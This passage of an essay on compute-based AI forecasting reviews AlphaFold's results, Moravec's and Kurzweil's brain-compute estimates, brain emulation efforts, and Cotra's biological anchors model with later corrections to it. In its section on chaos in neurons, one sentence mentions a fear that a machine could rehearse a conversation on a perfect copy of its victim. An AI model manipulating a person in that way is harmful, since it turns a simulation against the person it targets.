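| Using AlphaFold 2 | One protein's structure | About a minute on one chip |

The petaflop machine that IBM promised in 1999 could have done 1.2 × 10^22 operations in about 140 days. The comparison with AlphaFold is rough, because AlphaFold's chips use less precise arithmetic and DeepMind surely trained many versions before the final one. Still, computers of about the right speed existed more than ten years before AlphaFold 2, but researchers lacked the method and much of the data.

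Determining the 100,000 known structures in the data would have taken 25,000 years of work, even at only three months each. AlphaFold 2 also depends heavily on related sequences, and its accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, the average score on the 2020 proteins fell by 6.1 points.

### Structure and folding in 2026

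The structure question is close to settled for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that teams in the 2024 round of CASP got the overall fold right for every target. Scores have almost stopped rising. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) think this is because most predictions already match the laboratory structures as closely as experimental error allows. Large proteins are still somewhat difficult to predict. A public database now holds more than 200 million predicted structures.

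Researchers can learn little about how a protein chain folds from its predicted final structure, so they still rely on simulation and experiment, with the limits on size and time described above. The learned methods also do poorly on the many proteins that switch between several shapes. Of ten such targets in 2024, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate.

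RNA, which also folds, is a useful comparison because the same teams predicted its structures with the same computers and methods available. Most of their predictions were poor when there was no similar structure to copy, and deep learning did no better than older approaches. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of training examples. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Teams submitted their predictions for the next round by the end of August 2026, and CASP scheduled the conference on the results for December.

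### Five data points

Thompson and colleagues report that compute explains 87% of the variation in CASP scores, with each tenfold increase adding 6.7 points. They looked through around 200 papers but found usable compute figures in only five cases, one of which is a guess. They had no figure for the first AlphaFold, so they multiplied the compute of a similar program, ProSPr, by four, acknowledging that this might miss much of the training.

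The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five systems. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. The systems also used different methods, and AlphaFold 2 had a completely different design from its predecessor, so the regression can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better ideas. Removing two databases lowered AlphaFold 2's score by 6.1 points, nearly as much as the regression's estimated gain from ten times the compute.

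A second analysis by the same researchers comes closer to isolating the effect of compute. It uses tests in which the Rosetta@home project, which runs on volunteers' computers, used more computing power with the same method. For the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100. Rosetta started at about 32 points, so reaching 90 at that rate would take nearly 200 further tenfold increases. (The paper's text gives the gain as 3%, which doesn't match its own table. If the true figure were 3 points, Rosetta would still need about 19.) Compute explained 77% of the variation in these tests too, so a high percentage doesn't show that more compute will solve the problem.

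The five points are no better for predicting dates. Thompson and colleagues estimate that compute grew by 145% a year, but the year accounts for only 16% of the variation in compute, and the growth is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### An estimate for one method

A forecaster can use an estimate like the one behind Blue Gene to predict roughly when the computing power for a particular method will become affordable. If the method is known to work, the problem will likely be solved by then, provided compute keeps growing. Another method may succeed sooner, as AlphaGo's did in Go with far less searching than brute force required.

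For proteins, even the latest date was doubtful, because nobody knew whether the simulated forces were accurate enough for large chains. Jumper and colleagues name this as an obstacle to the physical approach, along with the amount of computing it requires. A forecast that a petaflop machine would solve structure prediction would have been more than ten years too early, and simulation still could not handle ordinary proteins when AlphaFold 2 appeared. Counting operations could not have predicted that date, because it also depended on cheap genetic sequencing, decades of laboratory work and a new neural network design.

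## Brain simulation and forecasts from the brain's computing power

Forecasters have made the same kind of estimate for the human brain. They estimate how much computation a brain performs each second, extend the trend in falling computing prices, and find the year when an affordable machine will match it. The best-known forecasts come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Neither thought hardware alone would be enough, so each also had a view about where the software would come from. They were fairly accurate about hardware prices and may yet be accurate about the date of human-level ability, but Kurzweil was mostly wrong about the source of the software.

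### Scaling up from the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by comparing the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with robot vision programs that do the same job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needs around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

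That last multiplication is the weakest step. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give only 10^12. He scaled by neuron count in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and got 10^13. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

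Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the work of an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. If so, the nearly equal play of Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

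His explanation for the slow progress of AI is more convincing. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept working at around a million instructions a second because they bought cheaper and cheaper machines. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Moravec and Hanson (1998) discussed whether the speed of progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that, if it did, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies later concentrated computing in a few places but continued to hire researchers.

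### Kurzweil's estimate

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020, in line with the predictions in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A formula in the 2001 essay gave 2023 for a $1,000 machine.

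AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument of Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He expected the profound change he called the singularity in about 2045, when the computers produced in a year would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. AI Impacts found it unclear why this change would require a factor as large as a billion.

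Kurzweil thought a bad estimate of the brain's computing power would do little harm to a forecast, because computing was getting cheaper so quickly. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every year, an estimate too low by a factor of 100 makes the forecast only six or seven years too early. This argument works well for small errors, but it depends on the rate of growth.

### Checking the forecasts

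That rate turned out lower than Kurzweil expected. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's 2024 book for The Spectator, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations a second in 2005 and about 48 billion by the time of the review, which is a doubling about every nineteen months, or a tenfold increase about every five years. Kurzweil gives a higher recent figure of half a trillion per dollar in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. On these figures, $1,000 bought between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^14 calculations a second in about 2024. Carlsmith (2020) describes an earlier chip in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that did about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost about $10,000.

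| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 by about 2030 | Roughly met |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 in a supercomputer by 2010 | Met in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by 2020 to 2023 | Missed; 40 to 400 times short in about 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Not yet due |

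The comparison is rough, because Moravec counted ordinary computer instructions and makers of AI chips count simpler, less precise arithmetic. If prices keep falling at the 2005 to 2024 rate, Kurzweil's $1,000 machine will arrive between about 2032 and 2037, missing his forecast by more than the few years he allowed for. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14, which makes the old forecast look much more accurate. The lower estimate may well be closer to the truth, but he can't fairly claim credit for meeting it, because he adopted it after making the forecast.

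Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising water slowly floods. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the peaks to flood within half a century, by the late 2040s. As of December 2026, AI systems outperform most experts at much of mathematics and programming, while robots remain clumsy at ordinary physical work. The order has been about right, except that fluent conversation came much earlier than he expected.

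Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 seemed eccentric for twenty years but no longer does. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a bet on the question with stricter rules, including two-hour interviews, and it remains unsettled.

Neither man's $1,000 threshold had much to do with this. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of people could do the work for less. Companies have since spent far more than that to train a single model, because they can copy it and sell it to millions of customers.

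### Where the software came from

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for a machine to think, and expected brain research to supply the software. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out what each region did, and build machines on the same principles. He estimated that the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year, and argued that good models followed quickly once the data existed. One of his examples was Lloyd Watts's working model of the brain's pathways for hearing. He thought that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan a living brain from inside. Computerwoche lists a computer able to simulate the entire human brain among his forecasts for 2025.

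Engineers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training large neural networks on text, images and other data. The networks learned their skills from this data rather than having them copied from brain scans. Neuroscience contributed the original idea of a network of simple connected units, but not the detailed designs Kurzweil was counting on.

His 2001 essay also contains a forecast much closer to what happened. He wrote that computers would learn to read by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature, but he ranked copying the brain as the more compelling plan. By 2024 he had changed his emphasis. A Cato Institute review describes his latest book as crediting networks that learn from examples, which became practical once computing power and training examples were cheap.

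Moravec did better at predicting how machines would learn. He had noticed that programs running at a million instructions a second worked best when experts wrote every detail by hand, while those with a hundred times as much computing power did better by learning from examples. He predicted that big computers "at the factory" would process large training sets and that makers would then copy the results into many smaller machines. He was thinking of robots, but his prediction fairly describes how companies now train and distribute language models.

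### How much calculation a brain does

The argument between 10^14 and 10^16 concerns a small part of the range that other researchers have proposed. AI Impacts collected these estimates, in FLOP per second:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| John von Neumann's early estimate, 1958 | 10^11 |
| Scaling up from a part such as the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Signals crossing the synapses, the junctions between neurons | 10^12 to 10^17 |
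| Communication between neurons | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Some nonlinear behaviour within each neuron | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Proteins and other fine structure | About 10^21 |
| The brain's energy use and the physical limits of computing | 10^22 to 10^23 |
| The random motion of molecules | 10^43 |

The full range spans 32 orders of magnitude. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every five years, that is 160 years of growth, which would make any forecast based on the range useless. In an informal poll, most experts favoured a range of 10^18 to 10^25, which still spans 35 years of growth.

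Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Reproducing every molecule's movements takes far more computing than running a machine that can do a person's job. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, estimated only the computing needed to do the job. He finds estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 plausible, a range that spans about 20 years of hardware growth. He concludes that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need over 10^21.

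A task might need less computing than even these figures suggest, because the most efficient way to do it may be nothing like the brain's. The figures also cover only the computing needed to run a finished system. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's report uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A machine as fast as a brain could therefore take far too long to train a mind. Ajeya Cotra tries to deal with this problem in her biological anchors forecast.

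Experts disagree partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple neuron models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the brain's full biological complexity and want evidence before leaving anything out. Because so little is known about what most brain circuits do, the starting point can determine how much detail an expert concludes is necessary.

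### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's timetable in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software has to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

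Allen and Greaves argued that the brain would not be understood in time because of the complexity brake, the tendency of each discovery to reveal something more complicated underneath. Breakthroughs in neuroscience, such as the discovery that the adult brain can rewire itself, also arrive irregularly. Duplicating a brain would require the same understanding, because a scan shows how the parts connect but not how they behave. Allen and Greaves compared relying on a scan to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy.

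Kurzweil replied that the brain's design has to be simpler than it looks. The genome holds only about a billion bytes, and after removing repetition, he estimated that the brain's initial design takes up about 100 million bytes. He inferred that the brain repeats a limited number of patterns, so researchers could understand a region without studying every connection. But a genome contains instructions for growing a brain, not a description of the finished structure, and short instructions can produce a result that is very hard to analyse. The logistic map, for example, can behave chaotically even though its rule fits on one line. Kurzweil also accepted that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

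Cannon (2011) gave a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. This is right in general, but brain scans turned out to be a poor example.

An experiment that Carlsmith describes suggests that better scanners alone would not be enough for us to understand the brain. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to study an old microprocessor whose every part they could observe and control. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip processed information. Since complete data on a simple chip yielded so little understanding, we can't assume that doubling the amount of brain data every year would double our understanding of the brain every year.

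Allen and Greaves were therefore largely right about neuroscience. They were wrong to expect the same brake to slow efforts to build AI from scratch, because engineers made rapid progress by training networks whose inner workings they understood poorly.

### Can anyone model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is impossible on any timetable. To build a machine with some ability, they argue, engineers need a mathematical model of the system that has the ability. They describe the human mind and brain as a complex system, which changes its own parts and their interactions, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in each new context. They argue that no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour, so no computer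 can have the abilities that depend on that system. More data does not help, they add, because the past behaviour of a system that keeps changing is never a representative sample of its future behaviour.

The last point is a good reason to distrust any model in conditions far from its training data. Lorenz raised the same difficulty about climate records from a single regime. But it doesn't follow that a model must fail everywhere. Weather forecasters make useful predictions about a complex system with models they know are incomplete.

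The premise that engineers need a model of the original system is much weaker. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without a model of how they fold, and evolution produced the brain without any model. Landgrebe and Smith had argued that machines would never manage open-ended human conversation, but within months of their book's publication, millions of people were having such conversations with language models. A defender can reply that this is imitation and that it breaks down in unfamiliar situations, as it sometimes does. The claim is then about how often and how badly the systems fail, which people can test without settling whether the mind has a mathematical model.

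### A human brain in ten years

Other researchers tried to build the model directly. The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which began in 2005 on one of IBM's Blue Gene machines. In a talk in Oxford in 2009, he said his team could build a human brain in ten years.

In 2013, the European Union backed the idea with the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and Markram lost control of the project in 2015. That year his group published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending around €600 million. It had produced brain atlases, shared computing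 tools and a large body of research, but no simulated human brain.

More computing power would not have made the forecast correct. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that large clusters of graphics chips have since run simulations approaching the human brain in size, with greatly simplified neurons. For simulations of mammal brains, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of moving data between chips. A more basic problem is that nobody has measured most of the numbers the simulated neurons need.

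The same researchers distinguish simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which reproduces what a system does by reproducing the causes inside it. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it was missing.

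### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a much cleaner test of whether computing can make up for missing knowledge. It has 302 neurons with about 7,000 connections, and biologists published the wiring diagram in 1986. Kurzweil's method of estimating the brain's computing power, which assumes 200 calculations a second for each connection, gives 1.4 million calculations a second for the worm. A $10,000 workstation of the mid-1980s could run at roughly that speed. The chip that Carlsmith priced in 2020 was about 70 million times faster.

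Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, said that no model captured even half of the nervous system's biological behaviour. A wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds, and it leaves out chemicals that spread between cells and change how groups of cells behave. AI Impacts adds that lack of funding was part of the reason. This is plausible, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

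Brain simulation had progressed by 2025, mostly because researchers had better data. Models of the worm that combine its wiring with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. Researchers have mapped several complete adult fruit fly brains, and whole-brain models based on such maps reproduce the known activity of some circuits. A single graphics chip can simulate a nervous system of that size. Since 2008, the amount of information researchers can record from living neurons has grown about a hundredfold. They can now follow activity across nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish and in about a million neurons of a mouse's cortex. No method yet records every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons.

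The cost of reconstructing a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher because mammal neurons are larger and more tangled.

Computing has advanced faster than this work. In November 2025, a team including the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but the team did not have measurements from a real mouse for most of those synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first collecting complete data on the worm, zebrafish and fly, partly to find out which biological details an emulation can leave out.

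### Chaos in neurons

Even perfect data might not let anyone predict what a particular brain will do. AI Impacts argues that neurons can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time typically under a second. A copy of someone's brain, however accurate, would soon behave differently from the original. If small disturbances grow all the way from molecules to behaviour, emulating a particular brain's future is impossible.

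AI Impacts puts the limit at about a second, which is a little too strict. By the earlier formula for forecast range, a copy with a starting error of 1% of the tolerance would stay within the tolerance for 4.6 Lyapunov times, and one accurate to a part in ten billion would do so for 23, which is still less than half a minute. AI Impacts suggests that after that, a friend who knows roughly how someone tends to behave might predict their behavior better than a simulation of every neuron, just as historical averages predict next month's weather better than a detailed forecast does.

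It is uncertain how much of the brain's activity this covers. Kurzweil described chaos in a network of neurons as a brief stage that dies down within a fraction of a second and leaves a stable pattern, which is the network's decision. As evidence, he cited an experiment in San Diego that connected electronic neurons to a network of real ones from spiny lobsters. The mixed network behaved like the natural one. If many starting states lead to the same pattern, small errors in the starting state do not matter, much as a protein can reach one folded shape from many starting positions. AI Impacts accepts that some parts of the brain are not chaotic and that others may have predictable statistics.

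The argument matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to upload a particular person's mind, or who fears a machine could rehearse a conversation on a perfect copy of its victim, but it matters much less for forecasting what machines will be able to do. A tiny disturbance would also make the original brain behave differently a minute later, but the person could still speak French or do long division. Those skills persist despite the chaos, so a machine can have them without matching the brain's activity from moment to moment.

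AI Impacts suggests that chaos could still limit ability in one way: the brain might depend on chaos that amplifies quantum effects, which an ordinary computer may be unable to copy. Practically all neuroscientists reject the idea that the brain needs quantum mechanics. AI Impacts nonetheless concludes that anyone who believed in human-level AI mainly because brain emulation seemed possible should become less confident. That was reasonable for someone relying on emulation, but the AI systems of 2026 learned to write, program and prove theorems without emulating any brain.

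## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing it takes to run a brain. In her draft *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to train a machine with a brain's abilities, and when someone could afford it. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

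No machine had changed the world that much by December 2026, so it is too early to judge the forecast date. But Cotra built her forecast from separate numerical assumptions, and several years of data now exist for most of them.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra took the brain's computing power to be about 10^15 FLOP per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range. She then compared natural systems with engineered ones, and AI programs with animals of similar computing power, such as a StarCraft program with a honeybee. Based on these comparisons, she assumed that a machine would need ten times the brain's computing power, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

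To get from running such a machine to training it, she assumed that each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training sets, would account for about 10 of those operations. The machine would then have 10^15 parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Scaling laws from earlier projects implied that training it would take about

H × 10^30 FLOP,

where H depends on the horizon, the time the machine has to wait to find out how well it did. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, but someone who starts a company may wait ten years. (Researchers now also use "time horizon" for the length of task an AI can complete, which is a different quantity.) Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, and each step up multiplied the training compute by a thousand.

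She tried three other starting points. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second through about 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence performs 10^24 FLOP. For evolution, she multiplied 10^20 animals by 10^5 FLOP per second each and by the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, which gives 10^41 FLOP. This estimate treats every animal as a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that the rest hardly affect the total. The last anchor treats the human genome as a model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and a long horizon.

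| Anchor | Simple estimate (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight | Years for better methods to halve it | Largest total reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10^30 | 10^31 | 20% | 3 | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10^33 | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10^36 | 10^38 | 15% | 2 | 10,000-fold |
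| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% | 2 | 100,000-fold |

The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The simple estimate based on a human lifetime was hard to believe even in 2020, because training GPT-3 had used almost that much computation and GPT-3 plainly did not have human-level intelligence.

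### What somebody could afford

A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon model would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars to train. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable.

She assumed the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Each halving had recently taken three or four years, but she thought new chips would restore the older, faster trend. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of national output. The third trend was algorithmic progress, which means better methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. She expected it to halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, up to the limits in the table.

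On these assumptions, the largest training run by 2040 would cost about $180 billion and use 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Better methods would make that equivalent to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, still only a sixth of the medium-horizon requirement. Cotra gave each anchor a wide range of uncertainty, then combined the anchors into one distribution of dates.

Other people got very different dates from the same spreadsheet. Alexander reweighted the anchors, cut the limit on spending to 0.1% of output, and made a few other changes, which moved the median to about 2065. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used inputs from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who had taken part in a 2022 tournament. Those inputs gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls adjusting each number to what he believed and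 getting a median of about 2030.

### Scoring the inputs

To compare Cotra's assumptions with what happened, it helps to combine them into effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency from better methods.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) scored the forecast using Epoch AI's measurements. He took them from John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson that shared many of Cotra's assumptions.

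| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, crossing it takes 12/log₁₀(g) years. That is about 22 years at the forecast's 3.6-fold a year and about 12 at the corrected 10.7-fold. Correcting only the growth of training compute shortens the time from 22 years to 18, while correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens it to 13. The larger error was therefore in the rate of algorithmic progress.

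If growth continues at its recent pace, the error will be larger than these figures suggest. Cotra's assumptions imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude at that rate takes 30 years, which is why her median fell near 2050 and not in the early 2040s.

Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices well. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, against her forecast of $1 billion for the largest run that year. Alexander judges that her forecast for the price of computing was also close, though she had called her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". She did not account for growth in the length of training runs. Hadshar and the institute found that new data had contradicted some of the superforecasters' forecasts for these inputs by 2023, even though the superforecasters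 had two more years of information than she did.

### A target from 2012

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that had set the standard in 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

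That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, which Cotra reduced to about 1.3. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet test progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She admitted that the adjustment left "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust in the other direction. With the unadjusted figure, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 18 years instead of 22, so most of the error did not come from her adjustment.

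Hernandez and Brown had measured how much computing power researchers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 that was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the easy savings. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Developers of the largest language models were working on hard tasks, where there was more left to improve.

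Cotra also limited total algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed at most a thousandfold reduction in the computing power required by 2100, but methods that improve threefold a year would achieve this in little more than six years. Correcting the forecast therefore requires raising the limit as well as the rate. Alexander overlooks this when he claims that fixing the single term for algorithmic progress would have brought her very close.

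### Do better methods depend on more compute?

Estimates of algorithmic progress for language models now agree quite well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of openly available models, allowed for cheaper hardware, and estimated a threefold gain a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

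It is less clear that this progress would continue without growth in computing power. In 2025, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran some small tests for an Epoch AI article. The team reported that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances, and could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, partly fits this pattern, since it does better than older designs at today's scale but worse at small scales.

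This may be another reason why the AlexNet test gave a low figure. Suppose a new design saves half the compute on a small network and nine tenths on a large one. Researchers who measure the compute needed to match the small network's performance will record a twofold gain, while a company training large models gets a tenfold one. This dependence on scale also makes effective compute harder to extrapolate, because its two factors aren't independent. If companies stopped building larger computers, improvement in methods would probably slow as well.

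The measured threefold rate is uncertain. Some improvements work on only one family of models. Crox included a pessimistic scenario with a gain of only 1.5-fold a year, partly because critics think Epoch AI's approach does not distinguish savings on existing models from progress on new ones.

### An earlier trend that broke

Even the trend in raw compute can fail to hold. OpenAI's May 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.4 months (3.5 in early accounts) since 2012. That is more than tenfold growth a year, whereas Moore's law gives a doubling every 18 months to two years.

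*On AI and Compute* (2019) describes the responses of two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ryan Carey pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing four to twelve times more slowly than the compute used in these projects. Companies had kept the trend going mainly by spending more, and soon even Google and Amazon would be unable to continue. The post estimated that they had about two and a half years left from March 2019. Ben Garfinkel concluded, more pessimistically, that if recent progress had needed such enormous increases in compute, further increases would probably achieve less than people had hoped, and the pace could not last.

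Carey was right that the trend would end, and it ended before his limit would have forced it to. AlphaGo Zero used about 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. The trend implied about 500 times as much by the time GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but GPT-3 used only a few times more. Garfinkel's pessimism about capability looks less justified, since similar amounts of compute produced a Go player in 2017 and a program that could write passable essays in 2020.

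Growth was slower over the longer run. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used for leading models rose by eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, or about fivefold a year. At OpenAI's doubling time, it would have risen by nearly twelve orders of magnitude.

Constantin also considered whether slow computer memory might stop the growth. Over twenty years, arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster, but moving data to and from memory had become only 30 times faster. If memory remained the limit, and companies would not let the time spent moving data more than double, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, and something like GPT-5 would have to wait until 2040. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4.5 at about five times GPT-4's compute by early 2025, so growth had already passed that limit. Constantin had offered it as one scenario among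 several and listed ways around it, but forecasting a date from a physical bottleneck is still no easier than forecasting one from a budget.

### Davidson's model and Crox's report card

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach in 2023. In Cotra's model, little happens until someone can afford the final training run. Davidson assumed that AI would take over tasks gradually, including research on chips and AI methods, and so speed up its own development. His best guess was that AI able to do all of the world's intellectual work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it. According to Alexander, Davidson's model brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

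Crox's version of the model initially forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040. He then replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's, which by his calculation raised growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. He also cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
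| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's date, averaged over optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, was 2030. Alexander reports that date as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, but the faster growth rates account for only about half of the change. The rest comes from a lower compute requirement, which Crox based on his own judgment that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then worked out how much more compute they would need to do all of them. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. In his most aggressive scenario, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

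### Do brains tell us anything about the requirement?

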